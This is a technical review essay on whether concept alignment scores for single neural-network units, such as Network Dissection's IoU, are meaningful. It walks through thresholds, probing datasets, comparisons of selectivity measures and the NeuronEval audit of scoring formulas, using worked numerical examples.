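# Do concept alignment scores for single neural-network units hold across architectures, tasks and scales?

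## What a unit-level concept score measures, and what it would take for it to be meaningful

A concept alignment score measures how closely the activity of one unit, a small part of a neural network, matches the presence of a concept people can name, such as a lamp, a striped texture or a past-tense verb. Researchers use these scores to label units, hoping that the labels will make the network easier to understand and therefore to check. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known score, for networks that classify pictures. Researchers have since used similar approaches to score units in language models.

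### Units, activity and concepts

A neural network computes its answer in steps called layers. An image network starts from the colour values of the pixels. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, and the last layer gives the answer, for instance a probability for each of several hundred kinds of scene. In the simplest layers, every number comes from a *neuron*, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative sums with zero). Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors in the final answer, but nobody specifies what a neuron in the middle of the network should respond to.

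Convolutional networks, the standard design for processing images in the 2010s, apply the same small pattern of weights at every location in the image. The output of one pattern is a *channel*, a grid of numbers that are high where the local patch of the image fits the weights. AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, has 256 channels in its fifth convolutional layer, each 13 by 13. A *unit* is a neuron or a channel, a part of the network that has one number as its activity (or *activation*) for a given input, or for a given position in that input.

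Suppose that one of those 256 channels tends to have high values where a picture contains a lamp. To check this, a researcher needs a *probing dataset*, a set of inputs on which to record the unit's activity and compare it with concept labels. A *concept* here is a property of inputs that people can name and label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses the word more widely, for any distinct and reusable piece of information, whether or not humans have a word for it. Under the narrower definition, a unit could track a real regularity in the world and still match no concept, because nobody has named that regularity.

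*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) represents a unit's activity on inputs x₁, …, xₙ as a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and the presence of a concept on the same inputs as c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is 1 if input i shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Each input can be a whole picture, a single pixel or a single word. Almost every published score is a function s(a, c) of these two lists.

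Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show a lamp, and the channel counts as active when it exceeds a chosen cut-off. If it is active on 60 pictures, 50 of which show a lamp, then 83% of the active pictures show lamps, but the channel is active on only 50% of the lamp pictures. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures in both groups by the number in either group, which gives 50 / (60 + 100 − 50), or about 0.45. All three numbers are correct, but they give rather different impressions of the channel. Each measures how well the active pictures match the lamp pictures, for this set of pictures and labels, and none depends on what later layers do with the channel's activity.

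### Why a single unit might carry a concept

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) traces the expectation that single units will be selective to earlier recordings from single cells in the brain. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond selectively to simple stimuli, and cells in the inferior temporal cortex, later in the visual pathway, to complex ones. Researchers still dispute whether any one cell stands for a whole object, as a "grandmother cell" would if it responded to your grandmother and to nobody else. Convolutional networks roughly follow the layout of the visual system, so it was natural to look for selective units in them too.

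*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014, usually cited as 2015 in later papers) did the most to encourage the search. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million pictures from 205 scene categories. Each label named a scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and none named an object.

For each unit, Zhou and colleagues then collected the 60 pictures with the highest activity and cropped them to the regions that drove it. To estimate the size of such regions, they moved a small patch over about 5,000 positions in each of the unit's top pictures and recorded how much the activity changed. Workers on an online task marketplace described a common theme of the 60 cropped pictures in their own words and marked those that did not fit. The share that fit was the measure of quality. Zhou and colleagues call this share precision, while Oikarinen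 and colleagues, who treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict, call it recall. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a share above 75%.

Many units in the last convolutional stage responded to objects, including fifteen that responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The scene network had more object units than a network of the same design trained on object labels. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful that object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it is in the pictures (0.54). But 115 of the 256 units in the last stage detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

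All of this evidence comes from the pictures that activated each unit most strongly. For one lamp unit, in an example that Gale and colleagues reproduce, 84% of the top pictures fitted the label, but that figure doesn't measure how the unit responds to the many thousands of pictures below them. The six lamp units also differed, each responding to a particular type of lamp, so "lamp" is a fair label for any of them but slightly too broad.

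### Why it might not

A network need not give each concept its own unit. It can instead use a distributed code, in which each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. The idea goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986. The scene network has a mild version of it, representing a bedroom as a bed, a lamp and a wall together, each of which also appears in other scenes. Freiesleben (2023), who is sceptical about single units, asks in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* whether the point of neural networks wasn't to distribute meaning in the first place.

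Some units, called *polysemantic* units, respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, the images contained recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron isn't just detecting a shape that cats and cars share. If the lamp channel were like this, "lamp" would be a true label for it but would leave out most of what it responds to.

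A leading explanation of polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so that features share units. (A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, with or without a human name.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can work. The activities of n units can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and each feature as a direction in that space. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network uses these extra directions, its features interfere, because the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others. If most features are absent most of the time, they seldom occur together, and the nonlinear function can filter out much of the interference.

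Their opening example has five features and two dimensions. When the features are always present, the network represents the two most important in one dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network stores all five as the corners of a pentagon, so each axis carries a mixture of features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic units can also arise in a layer that has enough units for every feature, so a polysemantic lamp channel would not prove that its layer had too few.

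Before interpreting a unit, we should check whether the unit is a sensible thing to interpret. Suppose a layer passes its numbers on without any nonlinear step. If we multiply those numbers by an invertible matrix M and apply the inverse M⁻¹ before the next layer's weights, the network's outputs stay the same. But each unit in the layer now carries a different mixture, and nothing favours the old units over the new ones. A nonlinear function applied to each unit separately prevents this, because it acts along particular axes. Such a layer has a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture itself singles out. Elhage and colleagues give as examples the channels of convolutional networks and the neurons in the feed-forward parts of transformers, the design behind current language models. The transformer's residual stream, the running total to which its parts add their results, has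 no such axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but does not guarantee that they will.

### Five tests

So the lamp channel is at least a candidate for a label. Whether a high score for "lamp" is *meaningful* depends on what one wants from it, and there are at least five things to want:

1. The right concept scores higher than wrong concepts, and higher than concepts that are too narrow or too broad.
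2. The label and the score survive a change of probing data.
3. Scores from different networks allow a fair comparison.
4. The label predicts the unit's activity on new inputs, including moderate activity.
5. The unit plays the role in the network that its label suggests.

A unit can pass any one of these and fail another, and some of the failures are easy to miss.

If the channel responds only to table lamps, every picture that activates it also shows a lamp and a household object. A score that measures only the share of active pictures showing the concept therefore gives "table lamp" and the broader labels "lamp" and "household object" the same perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary unit and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" tie at 1 on the share of active pictures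 that show the concept, while "dog", "cat" and "pet" tie at 1 on the share of concept pictures that activate the unit. IoU ranks "pet" first with 1, ahead of "dog" at 0.67 and "animal" at 0.5. Since the unit is the same in each case, a failure to single out the right concept can be due to the score.

Even a score that handles breadth well can only rank the available labels. Bau and colleagues accept that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing from their labelled pictures. A less obvious problem is that a unit can score well on the wrong label when two concepts often appear together. In a collection of furnished bedrooms, for example, lamps stand on bedside tables. If the labels include "bedside table" but not "lamp", a channel that seems to detect lamps may well be labelled a bedside-table unit, with a respectable score. Even if "lamp" is included and scores highest on the bedrooms,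 adding street scenes might show that the channel also responds to street lights or the moon, and that something like "bright and round" describes it better.

Comparing scores between networks requires even more. Bau and colleagues describe their score as "comparable across networks", and much of its appeal depends on that. Suppose lamp channels in two networks have IoU scores of 0.10 and 0.05, measured pixel by pixel. The first channel may be more selective, or the second network may have a coarser grid, whose large cells spill over the outline of any lamp however selective the channel is. The ratio between the scores could therefore mean very little, even if both labels were right and stable under new pictures.

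Evidence from top pictures is weakest when the aim is to predict a unit's activity. For Oikarinen and colleagues, an explanation should approximate the whole function from input to activity, including inputs that leave the unit inactive. Gale and colleagues accordingly ask for both a hit rate (the share of lamp pictures that activate the unit) and a false-alarm rate (the share of other pictures that do). If the cut-off for the 1,000 pictures is lowered so that the channel counts as active on 250 of them, 70 with lamps, the hit rate rises from 50% to 70%. But the false-alarm rate also rises, from about 1% to 20%, and the share of active pictures that show a lamp falls from 83% to 28%. Someone who saw only the strongest responses would call this a lamp detector, but that label would give little help in predicting the channel's activity on the next picture. Moderate activity can still fit a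 label, though. Olah and colleagues report that curve units respond moderately to imperfect curves, or to curves at a slightly wrong angle, roughly as the label "curve" would suggest.

A unit might pass all of these tests and still have no effect on how the network processes lamps. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's function in the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues apply the same standard to a neuron for the word "blue". It should respond to "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. To test the lamp channel, one could hold its activity at zero and see whether the network gets worse at recognising bedrooms. One could also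 check which later units use its output, as Olah and colleagues do when they find that units for circles and spirals build on the curve units.

A null result from such an experiment is hard to interpret. If the scene network recognises bedrooms equally well without the channel, the channel may never have mattered, or the other five lamp units may have compensated for its loss.

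## Network Dissection on convolutional image networks, 2017

The 2014 study of scene networks relied on people to describe each unit, which is practical for a layer of 256 units but hard for a network with many thousands. Network Dissection replaces the human judges with a fixed set of labelled pictures. Bau and colleagues run the network on these pictures, without further training, and record the activity of each unit. They then score how well that activity outlines a single concept, such as lamps, in the pictures.

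### The labelled pictures

Bau and colleagues built the probing dataset Broden by combining five older collections. Its 1,197 concepts fall into six categories: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, but a scene or texture label covers a whole picture. A program generated the colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

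In Broden, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left", left out 29 very general words and kept only concepts with at least ten pictures. A unit that responded only to left legs could therefore get no better label than "leg". In a longer account of the same method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept that Broden lacks, and point out that a unit for the legs of wooden stools would score badly on "chair".

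The amount of evidence also varies widely between categories. The average colour appears in 59,250 pictures, the average object in 491 and the average scene in 38.

### From activity to a score

The method scores a unit in five steps:

1. Run the network on every picture and record the unit's *activation map*, the grid of its activity at each location.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all pictures. This is the unit's threshold.
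3. Stretch each activation map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in values between the grid points by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with each concept.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU as its label, and call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

If M(x) is the set of marked pixels in picture x, and L(x) the set of pixels labelled with the concept, the score is

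IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over pictures. To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with large activations has no advantage over one with small activations. But this also makes every unit active on the same share of locations, whether it responds to something as common as sky or as rare as a billiard table. Because the score is calculated by summing over all images before dividing, an image filled by one large train counts for more than several images with small, distant trains.

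The sums also leave out many pictures. For an object, they include only pictures with at least one object label, and the same rule applies to the other categories. Objects are not outlined in the texture pictures, so without this rule, a dog unit's correct response to a dog in one of them would count as an error.

CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later and faster version of the code, gives slightly different results because it uses a different function to stretch the maps in the third step.

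### What a score of 0.04 means

If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and trees cover 5% of them, the IoU cannot be higher than 0.10. It reaches that limit when every active pixel lies on a tree, so that the overlap is 0.5% of the pixels and the union is 5%. If the unit's activity has nothing to do with trees, about 5% of its active pixels will still land on trees by chance, which is 0.025% of all pixels. The IoU is then 0.025 / (0.5 + 5 − 0.025), or about 0.0046.

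The cut-off of 0.04 is nearly nine times this chance value, so a unit that passes it for trees is very unlikely to have done so by accident. But the unit may still be a poor tree detector. It can reach 0.04 with only 42% of its active pixels on trees, which means more than half of its strongest activity can be a response to something else. The active pixels that do lie on trees make up about 4% of the area that trees cover.

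For any concept, the IoU is o / (p + q − o), where p is the share of pixels on which the unit is active, q is the share the concept covers, and o is the share where the two overlap. In the table, p is fixed at 0.5% and q varies.

| Share of pixels showing the concept | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of active pixels that must show the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% |
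| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | impossible |

A single cut-off therefore sets very different standards for different concepts. A unit can pass for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels even when 92% of the unit's active pixels show something else, but it fails for a concept that covers more than 12.5% even when all of its active pixels show that concept.

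This also makes it hard to compare scores between concepts. The group behind the method, at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), published a results page for each layer of each network. The page for the last convolutional layer (conv5) of an AlexNet trained on scenes, *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, gives the best tree unit a score of 0.06 and the best car unit 0.19. If trees covered 8% of the pixels, 0.06 would be almost the highest score possible, and the tree unit might well be more reliable than the car unit despite its lower score.

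The real shares differ from those in the table because the threshold fixes a unit's activity at 0.5% over the whole dataset, while the sums use only part of it. The difference can be large for textures. If the 47 textures take up roughly equal parts of the texture pictures, each covers about 2% of the pixels there. A unit that responds to any fine pattern could be active on far more than 0.5% of those pixels. If it is active on 10% of them, with no preference for any texture, its IoU with each texture is about 0.018. It would count as a detector if its overlap with one texture were a little more than twice the overlap expected by chance.

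Results from networks that have barely begun training suggest that the worry is justified. After nine training steps, the scene-trained AlexNet had seen about 2,300 of 2.4 million pictures, and MIT CSAIL already counted 55 detectors among the 384 units of its third convolutional layer. Many of them had the label "chequered". After about 300,000 steps, the count was 101. By this count, the layer had more than half of its detectors before the network had learned much. The number of unique detectors is more informative here, since it rose from 10 to 38.

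Units can also score high early in training. At another early stage, MIT CSAIL found 166 detectors among the 384 units of the fourth layer, but they covered only 20 concepts. Many were labelled "grass", with scores of up to 0.14, while the best grass unit in conv5 of the fully trained network scored 0.13. The early units' label may still be right, since a unit that responds to green, finely textured areas may be a decent grass detector on Broden's pictures. It would be useful to test whether such a unit also responds to a green carpet.

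### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues also had online workers check the labels. For each unit tested in the scene-trained AlexNet, workers saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The phrase was either the Network Dissection label or a description other people had written for the unit. The test covered only units whose human description had already passed a first round of such ratings.

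| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human description judged fitting in the second round | Network Dissection label judged fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels score highest in conv5, where objects are common. Bau and colleagues attribute the low score in conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units there. This explanation is reasonable, but even in conv5 the labels score 20 points below the human descriptions.

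The 71% also excludes the 62 conv5 units for which people had no accepted description. If we count such units as failures, the share of units with a fitting label falls to about 54% in conv5 and about 22% in conv1.

Zhou and colleagues break the ratings down by type of concept. In conv5, workers accepted 86% of the labels on scene units and 75% on object units, but only 39% on texture units. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of texture units, so those units were not hard to describe. In some cases the two descriptions seem to be different readings of the same pattern. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method's label was "crosswalk". For another, people wrote "windows" and the label was "chequered", and it isn't obvious which is right.

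The ratings also do little to support the cut-off of 0.04. Workers rated labels for 194 units in conv5, while MIT CSAIL's results page for that layer lists only 99 detectors. The page describes the network after longer training, but unless the extra training made a very large difference, many of the rated labels scored below 0.04. Like the 2014 study, the test covered only each unit's strongest responses.

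### Rankings by architecture, task and width

Most of the experiments in the 2017 paper use the score to compare whole networks. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. It was also by far the deepest of the four, and Bau and colleagues conclude that depth seems to help. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, another very deep network, which came second.

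Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 object classes. This result agrees with the 2014 study, and Bau and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that a scene consists of many objects.

The study also covered *self-supervised* networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as restoring the colours of a grey picture or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. MIT CSAIL found 48 detectors covering 21 concepts in the network trained on sound, and 37 detectors covering 13 concepts in a network trained to work out how a camera had moved. The AlexNet trained on scenes had 61 unique detectors in a layer of the same size.

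The network that restored colours had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it received only grey pictures. This slightly supports the method. The general result about self-supervision comes from training tasks of 2015 to 2017 and almost entirely from networks with AlexNet's design, so it may not hold for later ones. It also does not show that object detectors require class labels, because Zhou and colleagues found many in a small ResNet trained to write captions.

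The counts of detectors are fairly stable when the same architecture is retrained from different random weights. Bau and colleagues trained three more copies of the scene-trained AlexNet and found similar numbers of detectors and of unique detectors. By contrast, mixing the units of one layer with a random rotation removed 80% of its unique detectors.

A unit's label can change considerably during training. In the scene-trained AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps. After 12,164 steps, MIT CSAIL counted 88 detectors in conv5, close to the final 99, but they covered only 29 concepts, compared with 61 at the end of training. One unit that ended up labeled "car" had previously detected roads.

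Changing the task has a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concepts. They classified the changes in the other 117:

- 47 units moved to a concept with a similar shape
- 31 to one with a similar texture
- 18 to one with a similar colour
- 13 to a similar type of object
- 8 to one with no clear similarity

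For example, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. It may have responded to something like white, streaky texture from the start, and "dog" may have been the best label only while most of the white, streaky things in the training pictures were dogs. The evidence does not settle this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that a unit's label describes exactly what it detects.

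Bau and colleagues also tested the effect of width. They removed the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, tripled the number of units in conv5 from 256 to 768, and connected the average activity of each unit directly to the final prediction. Accuracy hardly changed, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. With 1,024 or 2,048 units, it did not rise much further. Because the experiment also removed the fully connected layers, the extra units may not explain the whole increase. Zhou and colleagues later also tripled the width of every earlier layer except the first and again found more unique detectors.

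### Whether the scores are comparable across networks

These rankings depend on the claim that IoU is "comparable across networks". The procedure is the same for every network, but the result of the width experiment complicates the comparison, because the ranked networks have layers of very different widths. AlexNet has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, VGG-16 has 512 and ResNet-152 has 2,048, so ResNet-152 has eight times as many chances as AlexNet to match a concept.

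When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first instead of ResNet. They still use the plain count because they think it better reflects the variety of concepts in a layer, though they admit that it "might favor large networks". I don't think the ratio would be a neutral replacement. Once a layer covers the common concepts, each extra unit is more likely to repeat one of them, so the ratio is biased against large networks. The best evidence that ResNet's lead isn't due only to size is that AlexNet stopped gaining many concepts well before it reached ResNet's width.

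ResNet-152 also has a coarser grid than VGG-16 in its last convolutional layer. On a picture of the usual size, its grid is 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to about 2% of the picture, while VGG-16's is 14 by 14, with about 0.5% per cell. ResNet's width probably helps its ranking and its coarse grid probably hurts it, but the published counts aren't enough to work out the size of either effect.

The choice of labels also affects the count of unique detectors. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A network trained on them might have separate units for terriers and poodles, but these would count as one unique detector if the best label for both were "dog". Broden's object labels come largely from pictures of whole scenes, which look much more like a scene network's training pictures. Scene networks may really have more object detectors, but the size of their lead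 depends on labels that suit them.

Another defence of the count is that networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better at recognising 40 human actions. Bau and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the activity of each network's last convolutional layer. However, the supervised and self-supervised networks form two clear clusters, and the gap between them could produce a correlation even if there is none within either cluster. The best network on this task was the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on scenes.

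### The objection to the low cut-off

Freiesleben finds the method impressive but is less impressed by its numerical results. He objects that Bau and colleagues never explain why an IoU of 0.04 is enough for a unit to count as a detector, and that even the best units they show reach only about 0.30. He notes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off, and that these match only about a quarter of Broden's concepts. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane". One would hardly expect these results if a network stored each concept in its own unit.

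The complaint about the best scores is a little too harsh. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show two units for each of five concepts in three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293, the highest for a train unit in ResNet. If that unit's active region and the trains cover equally large areas, an IoU of 0.293 means that 45% of each lies inside the other. The unit's outline is limited to a 7 by 7 grid and a fixed number of active locations, so a unit could detect trains very reliably and still get a score like this. The 37 airplane units are also less puzzling if they respond to different views or parts of an airplane, as the lamp units in the 2014 study responded to different types of lamp.

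The complaint about the cut-off is much stronger. Bau and colleagues address it in the original paper, writing that other cut-offs would change the number of detectors in every network, but that "relative orderings remain stable". They don't give counts at other cut-offs to support this. Even if it is true, it supports only the ranking of networks, not the label on any particular unit. If ResNet has more detectors than VGG at both 0.04 and 0.10, we still don't know whether a unit labelled a tree detector at 0.04 is mostly a tree detector. The arithmetic above suggests that it need not be.

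A second threshold keeps the top 0.5% of activity. When Zhou and colleagues varied it between 0.25% and 4%, the labels themselves changed. Looser thresholds led to more units being labelled with colours, textures and other general concepts. Two units that matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched "brown" best once the threshold was loose enough.

Part of this follows from the formula. With 4% of locations active, a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels can reach an IoU of 0.32, compared with 0.04 at the tight threshold, so common concepts such as colours can become the best match. Zhou and colleagues take the result as a reason to prefer the tight threshold, because it brings out the more specific concept. I find this only partly convincing. "Horse" may be the right description of the unit's strongest responses, but "brown" would better predict the rest of its activity.

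The label of a unit that scores well above the cut-off can also be misleading. One of the two airplane units that Bau and colleagues show for GoogLeNet has an IoU of 0.144, more than three times the cut-off, but they note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as to jets. Gale and colleagues looked for this problem more systematically in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet units that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors, and found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

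## Eighteen ways of scoring the same unit

Gale and colleagues re-examined Network Dissection's detectors as part of a wider comparison of measures. They ran about 1.3 million pictures through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers in several ways, and whether the network contained any object detectors depended on which measure they used.

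One measure imitated the 2014 study of scene networks. It took the 60 pictures that activated a unit most strongly and found the largest share from a single class. Another, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares a unit's average activity on one class, μ₁, with its average on all other pictures, μ₀:

CCMAS = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

Some units in the last hidden layer had nearly perfect scores on these measures. Of the layer's 2,239 units, 14 scored above 0.9 on the first measure and 1,487 did on CCMAS. But no unit was a "grandmother cell", which would respond more strongly to every picture of its class than to any other picture. The best unit, for Monarch butterflies, did so for only 8% of the pictures in its class.

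Another butterfly unit scores high on some measures and low on others. Of its 60 top pictures, 59 show Monarchs, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the full set of pictures, and 72 Monarchs do not activate the unit at all. A lower cut-off includes more Monarchs. Gale and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest *informedness*, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which was 0.82 for this unit. They report that over 99% of the pictures above that cut-off show something other than a Monarch.

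The unit is better than that figure suggests, since it does separate Monarchs from most other pictures. Its informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of other pictures can exceed the cut-off. But other pictures outnumber Monarchs by about 580 to one, so anyone who guessed "Monarch" knowing only that the unit was active would nearly always be wrong.

A unit can have a high CCMAS for more than one class. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. A unit that responded to a single maypole picture and nothing else would get a perfect 1 for maypoles. Across all the units, CCMAS had a correlation of only 0.38 with the share of top pictures, and that share had a correlation of 0.15 with informedness.

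The results for Network Dissection's bus detectors are just as uneven. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus unit with the highest IoU (0.11) had no buses among the 100 pictures, out of 100,000, that it responded to most strongly. Units with IoUs of 0.08 and 0.07 had 58 and 52. The labels may explain some of this. Network Dissection counts pixels in Broden, while Gale and colleagues counted whole ImageNet pictures with one label each, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "parking meter" would count as a false alarm.

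### One function of two lists

Oikarinen and colleagues tackled the disagreement by auditing the measures themselves. They gathered 19 earlier evaluation methods into a framework called NeuronEval, which writes each as a function s(a, c) of unit activity and concept presence. The methods differ in four choices:

- the formula
- the source of the concept labels, such as a labelled dataset, human raters or another model
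- what counts as one input, such as a picture, a pixel or a piece of a word
- the probing dataset

The audit compares 18 versions of the first choice. A few methods do not fit the framework, including those that describe a unit's effect on the network's output.

Many of the formulas need a yes-or-no version of the activity. Let bᵢ be 1 if input i is among the unit's strongest responses, down to some cut-off, and 0 otherwise. The main formulas are then:

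- **Recall** = Σbᵢcᵢ / Σbᵢ, the share of active inputs that show the concept.
- **Precision** = Σbᵢcᵢ / Σcᵢ, the share of concept inputs that activate the unit.
- **F1** = 2Σbᵢcᵢ / (Σbᵢ + Σcᵢ), the harmonic mean of recall and precision.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one. Ties count as half.
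- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is Σ(Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁)Pⱼ. Here Rⱼ and Pⱼ are the recall and precision at step j, as a cut-off on the concept values moves from the highest value to the lowest.
- **Pearson correlation** = (1/n) Σ(aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c), where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation.
- **Cosine similarity** = Σaᵢcᵢ / (‖a‖‖c‖), where ‖a‖ is the square root of Σaᵢ². It equals the correlation if both lists first have their means subtracted.
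- **Mean activation difference** (MAD) is the average activity on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.

IoU uses the same two yes-or-no lists. Since F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), the two always rank labels in the same order.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the ground truth. Other papers, such as those by Zhou and colleagues and by Gale and colleagues, treat the label as the ground truth, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision. In the audit's terms, the butterfly unit has a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.05 at the top-60 cut-off. Its IoU, counted over whole pictures, is 59 / (60 + 1,241 − 59), or about 0.048.

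IoU, F1, correlation and cosine similarity are the same under either reading, but AUC and AUPRC differ, so the audit includes both versions of those two.

### The pet unit

The imaginary pet unit, active on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals, shows what each formula scores highly. The recall, precision and IoU values below come from Oikarinen and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from the formulas.

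| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall does not penalise a label that is too broad, and precision does not penalise one that is too narrow, whereas F1 and IoU penalise both mistakes. Correlation also ranks "pet" above "dog" and "cat", but it is undefined for "animal" because that label fits every picture and so does not vary.

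### Deleting and adding labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into tests that don't require knowing what the concepts mean. The *missing-labels test* starts with the correct concept and deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a concept that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases.

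A formula passes if more than 90% of units have their score fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This must happen in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

The real units came from eight settings:

- 1,400 output units of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, including units constructed for broader categories such as groups of animals
- 2,048 hidden units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet
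- 365 output units and 512 hidden units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes
- 112 units trained to detect features of birds, such as wing colour
- 112 classifiers for the same features, built on the image network CLIP
- 500 output units from each of two sizes of the language model GPT-2, each unit predicting one common token (a word or piece of a word)

Only two settings involve hidden units, which are the units people usually want to explain. Their correct labels are unknown, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the class or broader category with the highest IoU as each unit's label. This slightly favors IoU, although the tests check only whether damaging the label lowers the score.

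A small example shows why some formulas fail. Suppose a unit has activity 1 on 10 of 10,000 pictures and 0 on the rest. The correct label covers those 10 and scores 1 on every formula. A narrow label covers only 5 of them, and a broad one covers all 10 plus 10 others. The first two columns of numbers give the scores of these two labels, and the last two give the audit's average results for real units.

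| Formula | Narrow label | Broad label | Units whose score fell: missing labels | Units whose score fell: extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
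| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |

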